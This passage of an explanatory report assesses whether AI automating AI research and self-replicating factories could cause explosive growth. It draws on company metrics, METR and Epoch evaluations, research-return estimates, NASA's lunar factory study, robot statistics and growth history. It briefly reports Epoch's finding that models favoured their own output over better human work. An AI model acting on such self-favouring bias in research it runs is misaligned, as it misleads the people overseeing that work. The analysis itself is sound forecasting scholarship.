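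The speed-up test is a fairer comparison because the goal and the measure were fixed in advance. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so Claude is now far better than people at this kind of task. Real training programs have much less waste to remove, so a 52-fold gain on them is unlikely.

*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development by August, up from none in February, according to measurements the company published in September. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief description, under human supervision. Claude also collaborates on about 90 per cent of the work, doing large parts of it under close direction. The share that Claude leads can jump even when its abilities improve gradually,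 because a task it can almost lead counts as zero until a small improvement moves it into the total.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, measures effort instead. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 a day.

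OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

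Both companies therefore say that AI does most of the execution while people choose what to work on. Both have reason to exaggerate, since rapid automation impresses investors, though most of the published caveats weaken the claims of rapid automation.

### Evidence from outside the companies

The fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll is probably the least reliable number in the table. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warned about such polls in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

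*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

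METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, found that programmers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought they understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI and left those tasks out of the trial. The original result doesn't apply to current agents, though it is often quoted as if it did. It remains good evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

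In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

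The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias matters more for self-improvement than the average scores, because a system that runs its own research has to discard its bad results. Epoch's staff study AI rather than build it, so the test provides little evidence about engineering, where models are strongest.

METR, an outside group, had access to Anthropic's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing more of it might have narrowed the disagreement without ending it.

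The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar current division of labour in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. It says AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more sceptical. He told ABC News (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*, 2026) that years of attempts to have models improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

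Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

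Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. Ten came through referrals and personal contacts, and seven others had written papers on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, so the sample probably has too many people who already took the idea seriously. Company researchers know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they also work among colleagues who expect an explosion, and the interviews cannot separate the two influences. The belief is common inside the companies. The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the study's interviewer, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research".

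### Why more code need not mean faster progress

An eightfold rise in code means seven-eighths of what an engineer now adds is beyond what the same person would have produced in 2024. Some of this extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were worth having, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because no engineer would have spent that long on them.

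Hours of agent work are an even looser measure. An agent that tries ten approaches and discards nine works more hours than one that finds the answer immediately. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use.

Waiting for experiments can also absorb most of the gain. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write the code, four to run the experiments and two to decide what to test and interpret the results. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the whole project takes six and a half weeks, which is about one and a half times as fast. The researcher could use the spare time to start other projects, but those need chips too. If the company's chips were already busy all the time, each project would finish sooner, but the company would complete no more projects a year. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026,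 but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

Test results have a related weakness, because existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing between them (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). A model can therefore improve quickly on the benchmarks while the slowest part of research gets no faster. The model might also introduce more errors than people can catch, and a mistake in an experiment can misdirect later work.

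A gain in research speed does not necessarily compound. If AI doubled the pace of a company's research and the AI's contribution then stayed the same, the company would make two years of progress every year, but it would not accelerate further.

AI progress has accelerated by some measures. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which raises the yearly gain from roughly threefold to eightfold. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. AI's help with research could explain the acceleration, but so could the chips and staff that developers added throughout this period, or changes in how they trained their models.

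### Why estimates of r conflict

Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the returns to research, r, from past data. The software loop accelerates by itself if r is above 1, as shown earlier.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), the standard historical source, compares research effort with results in several industries. It expresses diminishing returns as a number β, and r is 1/β. For transistors on a chip, β was 0.2, which matches the r of about 5 calculated earlier. For productivity across the American economy, β was 3.1, so r was about 0.3, and doubling cumulative research raised productivity by only a quarter.

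Neither figure is about AI software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied software directly in *Estimating Idea Production* and estimated r at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for image recognition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research after full automation, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If probability is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 58 per cent. Using this range and other inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

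The estimates conflict partly because they count different things as output. Transistors are easy to count, but doubling them does not double a computer's usefulness. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistors, the figure of 5 would fall to 2.5. Measures of AI software have a similar problem. Most record only how much less computing a model needs to reach a fixed score and leave out improvements that let a model do something new, so they may underestimate r.

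The choice of input matters at least as much. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency 1.5 times a year, the number of researchers doubles once a year, and the computing power they use for experiments doubles twice a year. When an input grows steadily, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is the number of times the output doubles in a year divided by the number of times the input does.

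| What counts as research input | Doublings a year | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both, with equal weight | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Experimental computing only | 2 | 0.75 |

The same history can thus put r above, below or exactly at the threshold. The middle row is the most realistic, but its value cannot be put directly into the formula for a software explosion, which assumes that AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays fixed. If researchers and chips have equal weight, only half of the research input would then grow, and r would have to exceed 2, rather than the usual 1, for progress to accelerate. The role of chips in research therefore matters more than estimating r to two decimal places.

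### The compute limit on experiments

Researchers have to train models to find out which AI ideas work, and training takes chips. If more researchers can make up for fewer chips by designing better or smaller experiments, a software explosion could happen with the existing supply of chips. Otherwise, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing in research. If the two have equal weight and σ is below 1, an unlimited number of AI researchers working with a fixed amount of computing would speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

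| σ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of researchers and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought far more computing per researcher, which gave a σ of about 2.6. If that estimate is right, researchers could easily substitute for computing.

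Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. Those models have grown enormously, so a chip-hour in 2024 covered a smaller share of such an experiment than it had before. When they counted how many experiments of that size each company could run, computing per researcher had hardly increased, and σ came out at −0.1. A negative value makes no economic sense, so the natural reading is that σ was close to zero and that extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra chips.

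These results cover almost the whole range of possible outcomes, and data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which is right. All four companies were growing fast, and their hiring depended on fundraising and rivalry as well as prices. The answer depends on how often small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Small tests have revealed many useful methods, but some improvements shrink or disappear at larger scale. If small tests are usually good enough, better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, so the fixed stock of chips matters less and less. But if tests have to be near the size of the leading models, every improvement that makes those models larger also increases the computing power needed for each test.

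OpenAI supplied some indirect evidence in August 2026, when it restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, researchers allotted 59.2 per cent less computing to models of that class and 17.2 per cent more to other models. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the loss, according to OpenAI. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But the figures do not measure how valuable those experiments were, and people would probably find some use for idle chips anyway.

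### Two camps, and what would separate them

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell mostly into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks.

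The two camps disagreed largely because they pictured research differently. The first expected AI to take over more and more of the work, raising productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold. Any task that was hard to automate would soon be automated too, because everything else was moving so fast. The second camp expected less, for several reasons. Even if AI automated all the research, improvements might get harder too quickly, causing the fizzle described earlier. AI might never manage some essential task, such as starting a new line of research. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Research could then still become very fast, but people would remain central to it.

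Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the argument in advance, because each camp can explain away what the other finds. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, skeptics saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the other camp blamed poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI automates more tasks, skeptics can reject the claim that the trend will continue by replying that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

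Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing ideas and setting the direction of a research programme. Epoch's test and OpenAI's figures on planning indicate that current models are strong on the lower two rungs and much weaker above them. In safety research, newer models showed no clear progress at choosing between proposals. How quickly AI moves up the ladder is therefore more informative than another record in coding.

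| What to observe | If gains compound | If bottlenecks hold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a model to a fixed loss | Falls faster, even without faster growth in staff and chips | Falls at the usual pace or more slowly |
| Time AI takes to climb each rung | Shortens | Lengthens near the top |
| Researchers' working time | Little left that AI cannot do | Moves to new tasks that AI cannot do |
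| Computing for experiments that AI designed | Grows because the results are as good as people's | Stays small, or grows without better results |

The top row is the most direct test because it measures progress in software rather than activity. Companies can already track this progress but rarely publish the results. Chan and colleagues also recommend randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, and records of how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes on computing instead of salaries. No single measure would be enough. If computing took a growing share of the budget, for instance, AI might be replacing researchers, or experiments might just have become more expensive.

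If AI learns to set research directions last, outsiders might see little evidence of that ability until shortly before full automation, which would leave little time for warning. The first camp could therefore be right but have little evidence for its view until then. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report adds that research could speed up substantially before full automation, so it would be a mistake to wait for full automation.

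The camps also disagree about what would happen outside AI companies. A system that excels at AI research might learn chemistry or factory management from a few examples, or it might need large amounts of new data and years of trial and error for each field. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how little data models need to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether that amount falls as more AI research becomes automated.

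The clearest evidence on compounding would come from a company whose staff and supply of chips stopped growing for about a year while AI did more and more of its research. If its software still improved at an accelerating rate, neither hiring nor extra computing could explain it. If improvement slowed despite many more AI researchers, the most likely reason would be the limit on computing. OpenAI's restrictions in August were too brief to test this, and they left the total computing in the affected work largely unchanged.

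## Can machines make all their own parts?

An industrial explosion depends on closure, which means that machines can make all the parts of new machines, including the motors, bearings and chips. Industry as a whole already does this with people's help, but a single factory buys most of its parts from others, and the parts that are hardest to make in-house are often small and light.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

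A seed factory is a compact set of machines sent to an empty site to build copies of itself. If a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass, each copy still needs 4 tonnes of imported chips, bearings and instruments. If suppliers can deliver 40 tonnes of these parts a year, the factories can complete only ten copies a year, however many factories there are. The table starts with one factory and assumes that, without this limit, each factory could copy itself once a year.

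| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies a year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 | 36 | 76 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 | 224 | 624 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 400 | 912 | 4,912 |
| 100% | none | no limit | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Raising closure from 96 to 99 per cent quadruples the number of copies the same imports can support. This adds only two doublings, so it delays the switch to linear growth by two years. On Earth, suppliers can expand along with the factories, so the closure of the whole economy matters more than that of any one plant.

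Closing the gap is hard because every new machine has parts of its own. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a summer study for NASA, describes a design process in which engineers list what the factory cannot make, add machines to make it, and then do the same for whatever those machines need. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, the machines that make them contain 500 new kinds, the machines for those contain 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000. If each round adds nine-tenths as many new kinds as the last, the total approaches 10,000, and if each round adds at least as many as the last, it grows without limit.

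A finite set of machines can make every machine in the set, since existing industry already does this. Freitas and Gilbreath add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the same demanding standard, requiring the factory to make every component and every tool used to make them.

Small factories are at a disadvantage in making all their own parts. Suppose the bearings in a 100-tonne factory weigh 50 kilograms and the equipment to make them weighs 5 tonnes. Adding the equipment would remove 50 kilograms of imports from each copy but make each copy 5 tonnes heavier, and the equipment would stand idle for most of the year. A large economy keeps such equipment busy, so it can use far more specialised machines.

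### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design a self-replicating factory was that NASA study, which brought engineers and scientists together for ten weeks in 1980. They planned to land a 100-ton seed on the Moon. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The finished seed would be about 120 metres across.

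The team assumed that the seed would make 100 tons of its own components in a year. The team's estimates for the equipment this required total between 63 and 146 tons, so the real seed might have been well over the limit. Most of that uncertainty comes from the chemical plant, which the team estimated at 15 to 76 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

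The study's headline growth rates also depend on its assumptions about how the factories work. Its growth table allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. After ten working years, or twenty calendar years, 512 factories would produce about 51,000 tons a year. For its better-known figure of more than a million tons, the team assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy, so that it is finished sooner and can help build the next one.

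The study calculated closure for chemical elements. For each element it worked out an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process per kilogram of product:

extraction ratio = share of the element in the product / (share in the soil × share recovered)

Suppose a machine is 10 per cent aluminium and 1 per cent copper. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium but only 14.4 parts per million copper, and the study assumed that the plant would recover 93 per cent of each. Each kilogram of machine then requires 1.6 kilograms of soil for its aluminium and about 750 kilograms for its copper. If the plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil determines the total.

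| Composition of the product | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average resource use, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its mass by processing only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth, as what they called "vitamin parts". A factory without imports would need a design that avoided scarce elements.

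These calculations show that the necessary elements are available, but a factory might still be unable to turn them into a working chip. The often-quoted closure of 90 to 96 per cent comes from earlier studies of non-replicating space factories, whose vitamin parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Zachary (1981), describing the same lunar factory, which nobody has built, point out that people on Earth could also control it, by computer or by operating the robots remotely.

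### What printers and laboratory robots have copied

RepRap, a project begun at the University of Bath, built a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts by melting plastic and laying it down in layers. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes how the first version printed a set of its own plastic parts, which people assembled into a working copy. The copy then printed one of its own parts.

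By Sells's count, the copy's predecessor had printed 48 per cent of its parts, excluding screws and other fasteners. The share depends heavily on what is counted. If a printer prints 48 of its 100 other parts and also has 100 fasteners, including the fasteners lowers the share to 24 per cent. Sells projected that a revised design would reach 67 per cent, and that new print heads for resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic would raise the figure to 94 per cent. RepRap later gave a figure of 70 per cent on its website and planned to print electric circuits, though not the chips.

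Outside suppliers provided the plastic, motors, cable, heating element and much of the electronics. People supplied electricity and computing and did all the assembly. With that help the printers spread quickly. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimates that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years, which is one doubling every two and a half months if they all descend from a single machine. But this growth depended on enthusiasts with spare time and on an electronics industry so large that the extra orders made little difference to it.

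*RepRap* also discusses what counts as a raw material. A machine that starts with finished circuit boards does much less than one that starts with copper, glass and resin, although both could be said to make their own electronics. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that completes a working copy of itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot, when almost all the manufacturing happened elsewhere.

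Laboratory robots that assemble themselves are closer to the fuse example than to the lunar factory. At Cornell University in 2005, a robot made of four motorised cubes built a second one from identical cubes in about two and a half minutes. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University described bar-shaped robots that join together with magnets and can add more bars to become larger or move better. Both experiments show that machines can reproduce or extend their own structure, but they give almost no evidence about whether machines can make the parts, because people had already made every module, including its motor and electronics. At Cornell, people also placed the new cubes within the robot's reach.

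### How far factories have got

Ordinary industry already has the parts and scale that small replicators lack, so the test is how much of its labour machines have taken over. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, publishes the standard figures. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. The number in use rose by 9 per cent to 5 million, a rate at which it would double in about eight years.

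About a third of the year's new robots replaced ones that went out of service. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so even the industry's trade body does not expect anything like a doubling every year. Its forecast is based on something close to current technology, though, and is little guide to what would happen if robots could do most human work.

China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 per cent. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country's metal and machinery makers installed 78,700, an increase of 44 per cent. That increase is worth watching because an industrial explosion would have to begin with machines that make machinery. But metal firms make many other things, and the figures do not show how many of the robots help to build robots.

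People still far outnumber robots in manufacturing. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people, according to IFR (2026). South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, but that is still more than nine people for each robot. These figures understate automation somewhat, because the IFR counts programmable arms and similar machines but not computer-controlled lathes or ordinary conveyor systems.

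For decades, some plants have been able to run for long periods without anyone present. Freitas and Zachary describe a machining system at the American company Ingersoll-Rand that three operators and a supervisor ran in each 12-hour shift. Producing the same output by hand would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. But if those four people remained essential, raising output more than about sevenfold would again take more than 30 workers.

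Companies have usually promised more in their plans. In 1980 the Japanese firm FANUC announced plans for a factory where robots would build robots with only 100 supervisors. Within five years, it aimed to produce $300 million of goods a year there with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number. FANUC has since reported that robots at its plants can build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision.

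Even if such a claim is accurate, it measures how long the plant can run unattended, not how much human work it needs. People still have to stock it with materials, replace worn cutting tools, repair breakdowns and set up production of new models. People at other companies also make many of its parts. A better measure of closure would be the total human labour behind each robot, including the suppliers' labour. An industrial explosion needs that total to fall close to zero, whereas a plant can run its own assembly hall unattended by buying more finished components.

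Humanoid robots could take over the remaining jobs without a redesign of the factory, because they can use tools and workstations made for people. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes them as moving beyond prototypes and says reliability and efficiency are now critical for their use in industry. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced plans to build up to 12,000 humanoids a year at a plant where some of its own humanoids would work on the assembly line.

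Figure's results from a BMW car plant in South Carolina are more modest. The company reported in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over about 11 months and run for more than 1,250 hours. One robot working continuously, as Binder's growth model nearly assumes, would have run for about 8,000 hours in that time. Loading parts into a fixture is also much easier than assembling a robot hand, and the robots were helping to build cars rather than other robots.

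### The supply chain behind one chip

Advanced chips are the hardest parts to bring inside the loop. A single AI chip passes through a long series of specialised firms:

1. Miners extract very pure quartz, which manufacturers use for the crucibles that hold molten silicon. The Machine Behind AI puts the share that comes from one district, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, at 70 to 90 per cent.
2. Wafer makers pull the molten silicon into a single crystal and slice it into thin discs.
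3. ASML builds machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They depend on mirrors and lasers from a few specialised suppliers in Germany.
4. A chip factory, usually one of TSMC's, builds the circuits on the disc by adding material, printing a pattern and etching it, again and again.
5. Other plants test the chips, cut them apart and package them with memory.

Processing a wafer takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, according to You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*. Almost every step has to succeed. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9 per cent of chips undamaged, only 37 per cent survive them all. At 99.99 per cent per step, 90 per cent survive. Reducing errors tenfold can therefore make a failing factory profitable.

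*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* (LessWrong) argues that greater intelligence would be of limited help in making chips. Engineers do not fully understand how the manufacturing steps interact, so even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to discover how defects arise. EUV machines also take 12 to 18 months to arrive once ordered. The essay concludes that AGI with humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 per cent over two to three years. On that estimate, an industry growing at 20 per cent a year would instead grow at about 25 per cent.

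The argument about learning is persuasive for the first few years. Engineers can test wafers partway through production and try many variations at once, so they are not limited to the four changes in a row each year that waiting for finished chips would allow. AI would make better use of those tests. How much faster they could learn is uncertain, so the estimate of 20 to 30 per cent is best read as a guess.

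Investors may add to the delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will not pay for a thousandfold expansion of computing at once. They are more likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the returns before continuing. A thousandfold expansion would then need three steps, which would take six years at two years each, or twelve if larger projects need four years each. AI that was visibly doing the work of millions of people might persuade investors to skip a step, but more money would not immediately produce more lithography machines.

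### Could chips hold back everything else?

Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, doubts that chips would limit an industrial explosion. He argues that chips would be a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes, and that expanding the chip industry in advance can make up for long lead times.

His figures support the claim about cost. His central case implies about $3,300 of data-centre equipment for each worker replaced, roughly half of it chips. American industry has about $34 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure, or more than $200,000 per worker. Chips would thus be less than 1 per cent of the capital needed to replace a worker and equip the replacement.

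Suppose the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build. Firms must then start building eight times as much chip capacity as they would if factories could be built instantly, because demand will have doubled three times by the time the factories open. If chip-making needed 1 per cent of the economy's capital without delays, it would need about 8 per cent with them. That would slow growth somewhat but not come close to stopping it.

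The calculation holds only if firms order early enough and the chip industry can expand like other industries. Neither is likely at the start of an explosion. Firms that waited for proof of demand would be three doublings behind when their factories opened, and builders of lithography machines would first need their own suppliers to expand. Binder says he has not investigated chips in detail and could have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. This is plausible, because his capital data cover broad groups of industries.

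An input can also be essential even when it makes up a small share of costs. In 2021 carmakers around the world stopped production lines because they could not get enough chips, although the missing chips cost very little compared with a car. Chips were a weak link in the sense used earlier, and more steel or labour could not replace them.

Another answer to the shortage is to use older manufacturing processes, which do not need EUV machines and which more companies can operate. These would be enough for motor controllers, sensors and much of the electronics in a factory. But many of the chips that ran out during the car shortage came from older processes, and new capacity still took years to build.

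Running AI on older chips would take many more of them. If each older chip did a tenth as much computing as a newer one and had the same price, the chips needed to replace one worker would cost about $16,000 instead of $1,600. That would still be less than a tenth of the capital per worker, so older chips could probably support rapid growth once factories had made enough of them, though they would also use much more electricity for the same work.

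## What economic history and current data show

If industry could copy itself as fast as Binder's model allows, output would double every year or two. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). A drop in doubling time from 19 years to one or two would be far outside anyone's experience, but an earlier drop was larger, since farming societies needed centuries to double their output. People who expect explosive growth often cite that earlier change as evidence that growth can speed up again.

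### Separate jumps or one long acceleration

Robin Hanson, the economist who described the emulation economy, divided history into "growth modes", each with its own steady doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits these modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates are based on population figures, because people lived near subsistence and output rose roughly with their number.

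| Mode | Start of dominance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | about AD 2020 | 6.3 years |

Industry's date is so late because the changeover from farming is very gradual in this model. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson thought such a jump might happen within a century.

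Two changes of mode are very little to extrapolate from. A simpler version of the model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Growth since the late 1990s has also not matched the version in the table, which had the world economy moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11 per cent a year. Hanson gave the doubling time in the late 1990s as roughly 15 years, and the next doubling took longer.

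In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed instead that growth accelerates continuously, with the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the world economy. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the feedback loop behind this: more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people. The doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* fit Kremer's proposal well for a long period. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years, and those that ended in 1570, 1765, 1860 and 1900 took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15 years, but the next one took 20.

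Roodman fitted a version with random shocks to data since 10,000 BC. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. In the model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. Growth has been slower than the model predicts since 1960. When he used only the data up to 2000, the median year was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years.

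The early data may be too poor to support either pattern. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. At such low growth rates, small errors matter a great deal. For example, if estimates showed world population rising from 200 million to 400 million between AD 1 and 1500, but the true starting figure was 300 million, growth was less than half as fast as estimated, and an apparent acceleration since earlier millennia could disappear. Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

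A commenter on his essay accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable, but points out that a model with separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and does not fit the more reliable data since 1500 well.

Research on productivity gives some support to the idea that growth rises in jumps. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, and then began to rise by about 2 per cent a decade. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Equal yearly gains mean that percentage growth slows. For example, a productivity index that gains 2 points a year grows by 2 per cent when it stands at 100, but by 1 per cent when it reaches 200. On this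 account, even steady percentage growth would require occasional new jumps in the yearly gain.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

For most of history, better farming meant more food, and more food meant that more children survived. Living standards hardly changed, but there were more people who might invent something. In the twentieth century, the link between output and population broke. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* dates the break to 1960. According to Open Philanthropy, women in most of the world now have fewer children even though many people are better off. Higher output still makes people richer, but it no longer produces a matching increase in the number of inventors.

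Machine workers could restore the link because an economy can build more of them however many children people have. Growth would then accelerate again if the returns to research, r, were high enough. The long-run record supports the AI argument mainly as evidence that such a loop may have operated before, with human workers.

Falling birth rates cannot be the whole explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. A plausible reason is that a growing share of people received an education and went into research, which made up for slower population growth. Roodman thinks economists cannot explain this steadiness as simply as they can explain acceleration. It is therefore risky to assume that growth of about 2 per cent will always continue, or that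 it will change as soon as machines start inventing things.

### What earlier automation did to growth

Machines have already transformed whole industries without a visible change in this trend. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. The economist James Bessen estimates that machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but the number of weavers rose for decades because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. Cheaper computing did not raise growth for long either.

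Even the end of mass farm work had a modest effect on annual growth, because it happened slowly. Suppose the 40 per cent of workers in farming all moved to other jobs and became as productive as everyone else. The rest of the economy would have 100 workers for every 60 it had before, so it would produce two-thirds more. Over a century, that adds about half a per cent a year to output. If the same change took ten years, it would add about 5 per cent a year.

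The past is thus good evidence about automation that takes generations and leaves other work for people to move into. The two sides disagree about whether AI will be different in those respects, so the historical average cannot settle the dispute.

### Looking for early signs of a singularity

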